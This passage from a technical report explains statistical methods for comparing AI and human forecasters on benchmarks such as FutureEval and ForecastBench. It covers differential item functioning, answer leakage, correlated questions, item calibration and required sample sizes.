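where the sums run over the bands. Here it is (6 + 3.6) / (2 + 1.2), or 3, so a person's odds of being right were three times those of an equally able model. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, describe how the US testing organisation ETS converts the ratio into −2.35 × ln α. It treats values between −1 and 1 as negligible, and those of 1.5 or more in either direction as large. The example gives −2.6.

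The significance test compares the 58 people who were right with the number we would expect if people and models in the same band had equal chances, which is 51.6. The test statistic is

(|58 − 51.6| − 0.5)² / 6.77 = 5.1,

where 6.77 is the variance of the number of people who are right, again assuming equal chances. Without DIF, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

For a forecasting question, however, this result depends on a single outcome. If the event had gone the other way, every right forecast would have been wrong, and vice versa. The odds ratio would have been 1/3 instead of 3, with the same significance, and the same 200 forecasts would have suggested that the question favoured models. The test can therefore establish only that people and models of similar ability disagreed. Organisers need to look for DIF in question families instead, where many outcomes can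 show whether one group is consistently closer to the truth.

### A regression for Brier scores

A regression can use the Brier scores directly, without sorting forecasts into right and wrong:

s = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG + error.

Here s is the forecaster's Brier score, θ is their ability, and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The equation is a linear version of the logistic regression that Cichrová and colleagues describe for right-or-wrong answers. β₂ is the gap between the groups at an ability of 0, and β₃ is how much that gap changes per unit of ability. If β₃ is zero and β₂ is not, the DIF is uniform.

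Suppose β₂ is 0.03 and β₃ is −0.02. At an ability of 0, models score 0.03 worse than people. The gap is 0.05 at an ability of −1 and 0.01 at an ability of 1, so the question family mainly disadvantages weaker models. To test for DIF, analysts fit the regression with and without the two group terms and check whether the terms improve the fit by more than chance would.

To analyse a whole family of questions, organisers can replace β₀ with a separate number for each question. These numbers account for surprises that hurt everyone equally, so β₂ measures the average gap over many outcomes. As with drift, the margin of error should depend on the number of questions, not the number of forecasts.

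### People and chatbots

*Position* (2025) argues that a test can validly compare two populations only if its items measure the same thing in both. It applies this argument to personality tests that researchers give to language models.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested two school-type exams for DIF between people and chatbots. The chemistry test had 22 questions and 931 students, and the university entrance exam had 40 questions and over 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots took each exam 20 times. The researchers used logistic regression and found DIF on ten questions in each exam. In chemistry, the chatbots did better than equally able students on a question that exploits a common misconception about table salt. They did worse on some questions that relied on diagrams or subtle wording.

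To see how often the method raised false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of human candidates and repeated the analysis 50 times. The regression flagged nothing in the entrance exam but flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of runs. All three correlated weakly with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend excluding such questions.

The paper's Mantel-Haenszel results are less reliable than its regression results. The two methods disagree about which group had the advantage on every question they both flagged, probably because someone reversed a sign in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis. On one of these questions, 92% of the students and 48% of the chatbots were right, yet the Mantel-Haenszel result indicates an advantage for the chatbots. The sample of chatbots is also smaller than it looks, because 20 runs of one model are not like 20 different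 students.

Even a change of language can affect how an item works. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of the items in a set of maths problems, and 32% in a broader knowledge test, showed DIF between English and another language. DIF therefore seems to be common in tests of language models, though none of these studies involved forecasting.

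### Bots and Pros by question type

FutureEval offers a rough comparison for forecasting. Metaculus reports the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros for each question type. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

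The average over the 93 questions in the spring 2026 column is −1.4 points, which reflects the overall difference between the teams. Compared with that average, the bots did about 1 point worse on yes/no questions, 4 points worse on multiple choice and 5 points better on numeric questions. If the teams' forecasting skill did not depend on question type, all three differences would be close to zero apart from chance.

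The samples are too small to say more than that, and Metaculus advises against giving the comparison much credence. Its 95% interval for the overall score, −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, implies a standard deviation of about 18 points for the score on a single question. If the spread is similar for every type, the standard errors are about 2 points for yes/no questions, 4 for numeric and 6 for multiple choice. The bots scored 6 points higher on numeric questions than on yes/no questions, but the standard error of that difference is 4.6, so it could easily be chance.

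The earlier results also suggest that numeric questions do not inherently favour bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots did 8 points worse on numeric questions than on yes/no questions. The later advantage may be luck, or developers may have improved how their bots handle numbers. The winning bot in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, builds a full probability distribution for each numeric question and checks it against the site's rules, though Metaculus does not claim that this is why it won. The multiple-choice results are more consistent, as this was the bots' worst format in early 2025, the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026.

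Each team submits one combined forecast, so bots and Pros can't be matched by ability, as a full DIF analysis would require. The Pros also had much more time for each question and could talk to one another, so a gap on one type of question may come from those conditions rather than from a difference between people and models.

### Biased questions or different skills?

If the bots really are worse at multiple-choice questions, that could be a flaw in the benchmark or a weakness in their forecasting. Cichrová and colleagues explain DIF as a sign that an item also depends on a second ability. Test designers should keep the item if that ability is part of what they want to measure and remove it otherwise. For example, a bot that gives far too narrow a range for next month's petrol price lacks a skill that forecasters need, but a forecasting benchmark probably shouldn't penalize a bot for entering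 a good forecast in the wrong units.

Stewart and colleagues' analysis of HarmBench shows how separate skills can look like biased questions. When they matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by overall score, 13 of the 398 prompts showed DIF. The benchmark has three categories of prompt: direct harmful requests, harmful requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they matched the models separately on each category, only one prompt still showed DIF. Most of the DIF may therefore have come from the developers' models having different strengths rather than from bias in individual prompts. Bias is still possible, because the category scores come from the same prompts. If a whole category were unfair to one developer's models, they would score low in it, and matching on that score would hide the unfairness.

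School tests show a similar pattern. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and maths items. Many of the predictive words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose.

Organisers of a forecasting benchmark could investigate a gap between question types by asking about the same quantity in two ways. For example, they could ask a bot for a probability distribution over the petrol price and also for the probability that the price will exceed $4. The distribution implies an answer to the second question, so both answers can be scored against the same outcome. If the bot's direct answers are consistently more accurate than those implied by its distributions, the numeric format is failing to capture some of its forecasting ability. If both are equally poor, the format does not explain the bot's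 poor performance.

Until someone does this, it seems best to report a separate score for each format. Dropping every question type with DIF could remove from the benchmark the skills on which people and models differ.

### Leakage as DIF

DIF can also reveal leaked answers when the groups are older and newer models. Suppose the two groups do equally well on live questions, whose answers nobody could have known, but differ in a backtest on questions that resolved in March 2026. Models with training cutoffs before March average a Brier score of 0.18 in this example, while those with later cutoffs average 0.08. The backtest questions were unexpectedly easy for the newer models only, which suggests leakage. The organisers can then compare the groups on questions from the same families that resolved after every model's cutoff. If the newer models' advantage disappears there, leakage becomes more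 likely, because an advantage from fresher knowledge would fade only gradually.

This kind of DIF is usually non-uniform. Under Zhang and Stadie's formula, a leak that moves forecasts halfway to the outcome would improve a weak model's score from 0.24 to 0.06, but a strong model's score only from 0.12 to 0.03. In the regression, with G equal to 1 for newer models, β₂ would be negative because newer models get lower, and so better, scores, and β₃ would be positive because stronger models gain less.

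Grouping models by cutoff date often fails in practice. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried it in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* on ordinary benchmarks, where newer models are usually both more able and more likely to have seen the answers. In one dataset with 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be free of possible leaks. In another with 69 models, the few old models were much weaker than the rest. The estimated effect of exposure on one maths benchmark was positive or negative depending on how the researchers weighted the items. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark released midway through the models' cutoff dates, which put models of similar ability in both groups.

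Xiao and Cheng then compared each model's answers to original questions with its answers to reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. They checked this test on 74 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on one benchmark in different ways. On average, training on the test questions increased the difference in accuracy between the original and reworded versions by about 19 percentage points, in favour of the original. Training only on legitimate practice questions had almost no effect on this difference.

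There was little sign that leakage helped some of the 47 public models more than others. Ranking them on the reworded questions gave almost the same order as the original ranking, with a correlation of 0.997. This test would not detect leakage that helped every model equally, so all the scores could still be too high.

Rewording questions is an imperfect test for memorisation. A model trained on a reworded version can pass, and reworded questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded maths and knowledge problems in about 20 ways each without changing the answers. The model Phi-4 got 93% of the problems in one set right in the original wording, but only 38% of them right in all versions. Strong models lost far more correct answers than they gained when problems were reworded, so a lower score on reworded questions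 could reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording rather than memorisation.

Rewording is even less useful for forecasting questions than for ordinary benchmark items, because the leaked information is a fact about the world, not just a string of text. A model trained on text that reports an election's winner can give the answer however the question is phrased. Changing the date works better because it gives a new question from the same family, with an outcome the model can't have memorised.

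### Search and market prices

Forecasters can also differ in what information they have. The cleanest way to study this is to run the same model with and without search, since both copies have the same training. Search should help little on a coin toss but a lot on a ForecastBench riot question whose 30-day window is mostly over. If the copy with search does better only on questions like the riot one, its advantage comes mostly from looking things up.

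How well a bot searches may matter less than whether it can search at all. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Their scores were so close that the differences could have been noise.

ForecastBench also has paired runs with and without the market price shown. Dominus compared 2,916 pairs from 30 runs and found that showing the price improved the Brier Index in 29 of the runs, by a median of about 16 points. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it.

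ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price, so if an analyst matched models by their scores on those questions, nearly every market question would show differential item functioning (DIF) in favour of the models that were given the price. The DIF would come from access to the price, not from flawed questions or a difference in skill. Organisers should record what each forecaster could see and compare only those with the same access, or treat forecasters with different access as separate groups in the regression.

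### Is the market's difficulty everyone's difficulty?

ForecastBench's adjustment for market questions subtracts the market's whole squared error. But in August 2026, Dominus found from 423,396 resolved market forecasts that when that error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's Brier score rises by only 0.67. This figure is the covariance between the two scores (0.0147) divided by the variance of the market's squared error (0.0218).

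The adjustment therefore subtracts too much on hard questions. Suppose the market's error is 0.05 on one question and 0.35 on another. The average forecaster's raw score is about 0.20 worse on the second question, but the adjustment subtracts an extra 0.30, so the adjusted score is about 0.10 better. A forecaster whose questions happened to be hard for the market gets a better adjusted score than an equally skilled one with easier questions. Chance can't explain all of this, since the same pattern appears when Dominus sorts the questions by price.

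This could distort the comparison between people and AI, because the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions all come from one round, while AI systems have answered up to 3,076 questions from 33 rounds. Compared with the full pool, the superforecasters' set had a larger share of questions with middling prices and a smaller share that were nearly certain. Dominus estimated that this difference would change a strong forecaster's adjusted score by only 0.0006, because the effects of the different price ranges almost cancelled out. That is about a thirtieth of the superforecasters' lead over the market, and it made them look slightly worse than they were.

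The estimate assumes that the superforecasters' scores vary with the market price in the same way as those of the 90 strongest entries, which is hard to check with only 57 questions. But the average entry's scores vary with price less than three times as much as those of the strongest 90. Even tripling the correction would bring it to only 0.0018, about a tenth of the superforecasters' lead.

### Finding forecasters to match

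Any method that matches forecasters by ability can give badly wrong results if the questions used to measure ability have DIF themselves. Suppose newer models know the answers to half of a backtest's questions, which improves their Brier scores on those questions by 0.10 and their overall average by 0.05. An analyst who matches by overall average will compare them with older models that are 0.05 better on every question than the newer models would be without the leak. The newer models will then look 0.05 better on the leaked questions and 0.05 worse on the clean ones. Half the benchmark will appear to favour each group, and the analyst won't be able to tell from the scores which half leaked.

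The usual remedy, purification, is to remove the questions that show DIF, estimate ability again from the rest, and repeat. Wallin and Huang warn that this works only if the remaining questions are free of DIF. In the example, purification might remove the wrong half. It is safer to measure ability on questions that could not have leaked. For ordinary benchmarks, *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests estimating difficulty from models that predate the benchmark. For a forecasting benchmark, it is simpler to match models by the forecasts they made live.

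Comparisons with people are harder because both benchmarks have few human forecasts. Matching also requires people and models of similar ability, but in spring 2026 nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot on the questions they shared, so an analyst would have had almost no bots to match them with.

Models are easier to collect, but many are closely related. Stewart and colleagues had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and they caution that models from the same developer share much of their training, which can make differences between developers look more certain than they are. Metaculus's eleven DeepSeek-R1 bots are an extreme case. A leaderboard counts them as eleven forecasters, but they share one model's knowledge and tendencies, so they are closer to one forecaster when comparing people with models.

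## How many questions and forecasters does a stable scale need?

The precision of a scale depends on the number of independent questions and forecasters, which can be much smaller than the number on the leaderboard. Eleven bots that share one model provide less information than eleven unrelated forecasters, and the same is true of eleven questions about one election compared with eleven unrelated questions.

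Two kinds of error limit the scale's precision. The first is chance in the outcomes, since a weaker forecaster can beat a stronger one if a few events happen to turn out in its favor. This error affects every comparison and shrinks as the number of questions grows. The second is uncertainty in the estimated difficulties, which matters when forecasters have answered different questions. It shrinks as more forecasters take part in both rounds, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

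### Chance in the outcomes

In FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that the bot team scored an average of 1.25 points per question less than the Pros on the 99 questions they shared, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.62 points. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98, the number of standard errors on each side of the interval, and multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the score difference on a single question.

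The number of questions needed to detect a true gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)².

A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of reaching that threshold when the gap is real. Detecting a gap of 1.25 points with that probability takes about 1,650 independent questions. The Pros answer about 100 questions in each of three seasons a year, so collecting that many would take more than five years. With 99 questions, the chance of detecting such a gap is about 10%.

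In summer 2026 the gap was 0.3 points, and detecting a gap that small would take about 29,000 questions. Estimating how large the gap could be is more practical. About 320 questions would narrow the interval to 2 points either side, enough to rule out a large advantage for either team.

Small tournaments are unreliable even under perfect conditions. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated a forecaster who always knew the true probability and others whose forecasts contained random errors. One who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

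The number of questions needed also depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work this out for a benchmark that compares AI agents with Polymarket prices. If the market says b, the agent says p and the outcome is x (0 or 1), the agent's advantage in Brier score is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

Only x is random, so if the event's true probability is q, the standard deviation of the advantage is 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q)). An agent that copies the market always has an advantage of zero. An agent that differs from the market by 15 percentage points on an even-odds question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that, at that standard deviation, detecting an average advantage of 0.02 takes 348 questions, 0.01 takes 1,392 and 0.005 takes 5,567. These figures are for a one-sided test, and a two-sided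 test needs about 27% more questions. The figures also exclude variation in an agent's true advantage between questions, which adds noise.

The bots and Pros seem to have moved closer together in this sense too. In the second quarter of 2025, the 95% interval on 93 questions was −28.63 to −11.41, which implies a standard deviation of about 42 points per question. With that much variation, detecting a gap of 1.25 points would have taken nearly 9,000 questions. Organisers therefore can't fix the number of questions permanently.

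Detecting two effects of the same size can also require very different sample sizes. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation between LLMs improves their forecasts, using 202 Metaculus questions. In two of its experiments, the log score improved by nearly the same amount, 0.020 and 0.022. The first improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.017) and the second was not (p = 0.18), because the changes in the second experiment varied twice as much from question to question.

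### Questions about the same event

All these calculations assume independent questions. If any two questions in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses this formula for repeated answers from one LLM and points out that the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Suppose a round has 20 questions about one election, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 3 independent questions, and 200 such questions would be worth only 3.3.

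Correlated outcomes affect a comparison of two forecasters only if they make the differences between the forecasters' scores correlated across questions. Twenty Senate races may all depend on one national swing, but this distorts the comparison only if one forecaster consistently favours one party more than the other does. If both give the same probabilities, their scores are equal however the election turns out.

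Even mild correlation between questions substantially increases the number a benchmark needs. If questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, each group provides as much information as about 2.8 independent questions. The FutureEval example, which required 1,650 independent questions, would then require about 2,970 correlated questions.

Metaculus proposed a simple correction for its 2024 tournaments, in which related questions count for less. One example was a set of questions about which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of

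log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship get about 6 in total. The standard error then depends on the sum of the weights instead of the number of questions. This correction moved one bot from 13th place to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which now counted as 1.5 questions.

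Metaculus acknowledges that its choice of weights is subjective. Under the formula for correlated questions, the weights imply a correlation of 0.5 in a group of three but only about 0.16 in a group of 64. A lower correlation in larger groups may be reasonable, since they often contain more varied questions, but it is an assumption. Many of the groups existed only because Metaculus had split numeric questions into several yes/no questions with different thresholds, which a benchmark can avoid by asking for one probability distribution for each numeric question.

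ForecastBench has a similar problem because it scores each dataset question on several dates. The superforecasters received 200 questions in 2024, according to slides from ForecastBench (2025), and Dominus counts 90 market questions among them, so their 521 dataset scores must come from at most 110 different questions. If scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 521 scores carry about as much information as 180 independent ones.

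### Can AI systems calibrate the questions?

The other source of error is the difficulty estimates. In test theory, calibrating a question means estimating its difficulty and discrimination from test-takers' responses. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in these estimates falls with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving the error takes four times as many. They also found that calibration requires fewer test-takers when they give probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers, which helps a forecasting benchmark because forecasters already answer with probabilities.

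Exam boards can calibrate items on thousands of pupils, but a forecasting benchmark has at most a few hundred AI systems. Many of these are built on the same models, and developers decide which ones to enter. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed about 1,000 entries on a public leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found only 50 combinations of model family and size.

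The difficulty estimates still looked extremely precise. When the researchers randomly split the models into two groups of 500 and calibrated the 14,042 questions on each group, the two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.992. But both groups probably contained models from most of the same families, so the correlation shows only that the estimates would hardly change with more models of the same kinds, not how well they would suit a new kind of model.

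Models from different developers can also make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for correlated questions, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro reports that the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

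This overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so the errors of two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 even though they shared no flaw. The test was also a backtest on older models. There were signs of leakage on 27% of the questions, but excluding those left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.78. A better measure would first subtract the error of a good reference forecast, such as the market price, from each model's error.

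Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether IRT works with test-takers like these. They simulated responses under three IRT models, using realistic question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used LLM benchmarks. Because they knew the true abilities and difficulties, they could check how accurately four estimation methods recovered them. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which are long-established statistical techniques; variational inference, which is a faster approximation; and a neural network.

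Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. Methods that could sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both are common on AI leaderboards, where models from a few developers cluster near the top and many weaker models score below them.

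Other studies have had better results with real models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, calibrated ordinary benchmarks with only 12 LLMs. They chose models of very different ability, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and gave each one up to 32 attempts at every question. They used the Rasch model, so they did not have to estimate discrimination. The difficulty estimates stayed stable enough when they left out one model at a time that they concluded 12 models were sufficient.

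This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, who warned about small groups of models in general, whereas Sun and colleagues selected theirs carefully and used a simple model. But leaving out one model shows only whether the results depend too much on that model. If all 12 have the same weakness, the difficulty estimates will be wrong even though they are stable.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, leaving out six test models and their close relatives. It then tested those six with questions chosen to suit each model's ability. With ten questions per benchmark, its predictions of a model's rank on a second benchmark were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of selecting questions. Item response theory (IRT) made the scores more valid, and the choice of questions made them less noisy.

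The largest of these studies to cover safety, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), calibrated more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks on 192 models. Three short tests, with 75 questions in total, estimated each model's three main abilities to within about 0.05 standard deviations of the full set's estimates. The researchers warn that the question parameters come from their particular group of models and that future models will need a new calibration.

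Even hundreds of AI models may be too few to estimate discrimination. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted three IRT models to the answers of 172 LLMs on 22 datasets. The IRT models that added discrimination, or discrimination and a guessing parameter, predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that difficulty estimates held up much better than discrimination estimates when researchers translated a test. Setti and colleagues also had trouble estimating discrimination with human forecasters.

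### What carries over to forecasting

The lessons about test-takers should apply to forecasting benchmarks too. Organisers need models with a wide range of abilities and should count related models as less than one forecaster each. If they estimate discrimination at all, they should estimate it for whole question families. They also need to recalibrate when new kinds of models arrive.

Forecasting benchmarks mostly can't reduce the number of questions the way short tests do. To pick the 75 most informative questions out of 5,000, researchers must already know how well models answer all of them, which is impossible with live forecasting questions.

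The precision of the difficulty estimates doesn't carry over to forecasting either. A maths problem has the same answer every time, so we can learn a lot about how hard it is from 12 models with 32 attempts each. On a forecasting question, repeated attempts reduce random variation in the model's answers but don't reduce the effect of luck on the single outcome, so organisers need more resolved questions from each family instead.

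Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text and found that this worked about as well as ordinary calibration, with far fewer resources. For one-off questions, organisers could train a similar model on resolved forecasting questions and use it to fill quotas of easy and hard ones. The model could not predict which outcomes would be surprising, so it should not replace difficulty estimates based on actual forecasts.

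### ForecastBench's 50-day wait

ForecastBench doesn't put a new model on its leaderboard until 50 days after the model's first forecasts. Bastani and colleagues chose this period because they found that they needed about 50 days of forecasts to estimate a model's performance reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, first took part on August 31, 2025, and was due to appear on October 20.

Rounds run every two weeks, so a model takes part in four by day 50. Each round has 250 dataset questions, so the model can have at most 1,000 scores at the 7-day horizon and 500 at the 30-day horizon. It has fewer scores on market questions because many of those take months or years to resolve. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, 1,000 independent questions are enough to detect a gap of about 0.012 in the Brier score, which is nine months of progress at 0.016 a year. The smallest detectable gap is larger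 in practice because many questions share a template and a data source, so they are not independent.

According to Dominus, rankings on market questions in the stability analysis level off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the models in the top quarter stay there after 50 days. If the rankings were random, 25% would stay. A 50-day wait is therefore long enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but turnover is still too high to put much weight on the order of the top five.

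A stable ranking can still be wrong. When a leaderboard adds new results to old ones, its new ranking will tend to resemble the earlier one because both include the same early questions. A stricter test would rank the models twice on separate sets of questions and compare the two rankings.

### A plan for a benchmark

Suppose the organisers of a new benchmark want to detect a yearly change of about 0.016 in the Brier score, which is the progress Bastani and colleagues estimated for the best LLMs. The table gives a plan that would roughly achieve this. The computed figures follow from the assumptions explained below the table, and the others are judgements that organisers could reasonably change.

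| Part of the plan | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in each monthly round | 500 from families and 500 one-off | Judgement |
| Question families | 50, with ten questions each per round | Judgement |
| Longest time to resolution | 90 days | Judgement |
| Independent questions per quarter | About 1,580 | Computed |
| Smallest detectable gap between two models in one quarter | 0.011 | Computed |
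| Reference models | 12, of which three leave and three join each quarter | Judgement |
| Smallest detectable change over a year | 0.017 | Computed |
| Human samples | Two a year, each with 40 people and 300 questions | Judgement |
| Margin of error for the yearly gap between people and a model | ±0.012 | Computed |
| Disagreement between links that calls for a new version | 0.02 | Computed |

A thousand questions a month is about as many as ForecastBench publishes now. Many small families are better than a few large ones. If questions from the same family have a correlation of 0.1 within a round, 50 families of ten give as much information as about 263 independent questions, while 25 families of 20 give only as much as 172. If the one-off questions overlap to the same degree as those in families of ten, the 3,000 questions in a quarter give as much information as about 1,580 independent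 ones.

The plan assumes a standard deviation of 0.15 for the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on a question, as in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's example. This is probably cautious, because Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market, on 57 questions, implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. With 0.15, the standard error for a comparison between two models in the same quarter is 0.15/√1,580, or 0.0038. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable gap of 0.011. The organisers should treat gaps smaller than that as ties, and wait for a full quarter of results before ranking a new model.

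Comparing models tested a year apart adds the error from the links between quarters. The 12 reference models should come from at least six developers and range from weak to strong. Models whose weights the organisers can store are best, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. Each reference model serves for a year, so any two neighbouring quarters share nine. If the errors of those nine have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 2.6 independent models, and the standard error of one link is 0.0038/√2.6, or about 0.0023. For four links, it is about 0.0046. Combining this with the 0.0038 from the comparison itself gives 0.0060, and a smallest detectable change of 0.017. The true error is probably a little lower, because neighbouring links share most of their models and some of their errors cancel.

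None of this accounts for the ageing of the reference models. Replacing three of them each quarter doesn't prevent it, because the other nine are three months older at every link. The organisers therefore also need a simple statistical formula as a reference for each of the 50 families, and paired runs of each reference model with and without current news.

For the human samples, the organisers should choose at most one question per family and one per event, so that the questions are close to independent. Two samples of 300 questions together give a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.15/√600, or 0.012. Half of the 40 people should return from the previous sample and half should be new. If the returning people improve relative to the reference models but each new group does about as well as the last, the improvement is probably due to practice. The 90-day limit reduces the number of questions left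 unresolved. On ForecastBench, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved after two years. However, the limit also prevents the benchmark from measuring long-range forecasting.

The organisers should start a new version of the scale immediately if they change the scoring, the question formats or the information that forecasters receive. They should also start one if more than ten of the 50 families drift or disappear within a year, though this threshold is again a judgement.

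The organisers need a numerical rule for gradual changes. Each quarter, they estimate how much the difficulty of the family questions has changed since the version began, once from the reference models and once by assuming that the families have stayed equally hard. The second estimate is noisier because luck in the outcomes doesn't cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.20 per question, as in the inflation example, its standard error is about 0.010. After a year, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.011, so a disagreement of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be due to chance. If it lasts for two quarters, and the organisers can't trace it to ageing models or a few drifting families, they should declare a new version.

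Under the same assumptions, three months of overlap with all 12 reference models would give a conversion between the old and new scales with a margin of error of about ±0.004.

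## What do current scores show about AI and human forecasters?

No benchmark yet follows such a plan, and existing ones support some claims better than others. It is easiest to show that one system forecasts better than another in the same round. It is harder to show that AI forecasting is improving, harder still to show that AI equals expert humans, and hardest to show that AI forecasts well in general.

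### One system beats another in the same round

Two systems that answer the same questions on the same date, with the same information, can be compared without adjusting for question difficulty. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes a comparison of this kind from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus entered eight models twice with the same prompt, once with standard settings and once with a setting that makes the model reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version won in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The evidence is a little weaker than that because all the pairs answered the same questions, so questions that happened to suit longer reasoning would have helped all eight longer-reasoning versions.

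GPT-5.1, the best of Metaculus's own bots, averaged 11.3 points per question with longer reasoning and 4.6 without, a large gap. Gaps near the top of the full leaderboard were much smaller relative to the noise. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide, so Wilson could not clearly separate any of them. The results show that the winner, GreeneiBot2, was one of the best bots that season, but not that it was the best.

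### AI forecasting is improving

When ForecastBench began in 2024, Karger and colleagues found that expert forecasters beat the best LLM on a sample of 200 questions (p < 0.001). In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. Dominus reports that the best AI system first passed superforecasters on market questions on June 29, 2026.

FutureEval's results against the Pros support the same conclusion. The table gives the bot team's average score per question for each season in which the bots were compared with the Pros. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better. The interval for summer 2026 is estimated from the p-value that Wilson reports.

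| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it 57%. At −1.25, the bots would give it 69%.

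The bots' scores show no improvement over the first four seasons, and a constant true score of −15 would fit all four intervals. The bots then gained 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The further gain of one point by summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784).

Easier questions could also narrow the gap, but they would make the score vary less from question to question too. The Pros' lead fell from about 0.48 standard deviations of the per-question score in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.07 in spring 2026. If easier questions had shrunk all the differences, the ratio of the lead to the standard deviation would have stayed about the same.

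There is good evidence that AI forecasting has improved since 2025, though the exact rate is uncertain. A decline in the Pros' forecasting could also have narrowed the gap, but AI improved on ForecastBench too, which uses different questions and compares AI with market prices and superforecasters from 2024. Both scales are unlikely to have drifted in the same direction at the same time by chance.

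The improvement comes from better models and, apparently, from outside developers getting better at building research and checking steps around them. Metaculus's best single-prompt bot fell from 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, even though Metaculus kept adding newer models.

### Extending the trend

In March 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench and the best LLMs had 0.103. On the Brier Index, the scores were 70.6 and 67.9. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over about two years. If improvement continues at that rate, the best models would match the superforecasters' Brier score in March 2027, with a 95% interval from February 2026 to January 2028. On the Brier Index, they would match them in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

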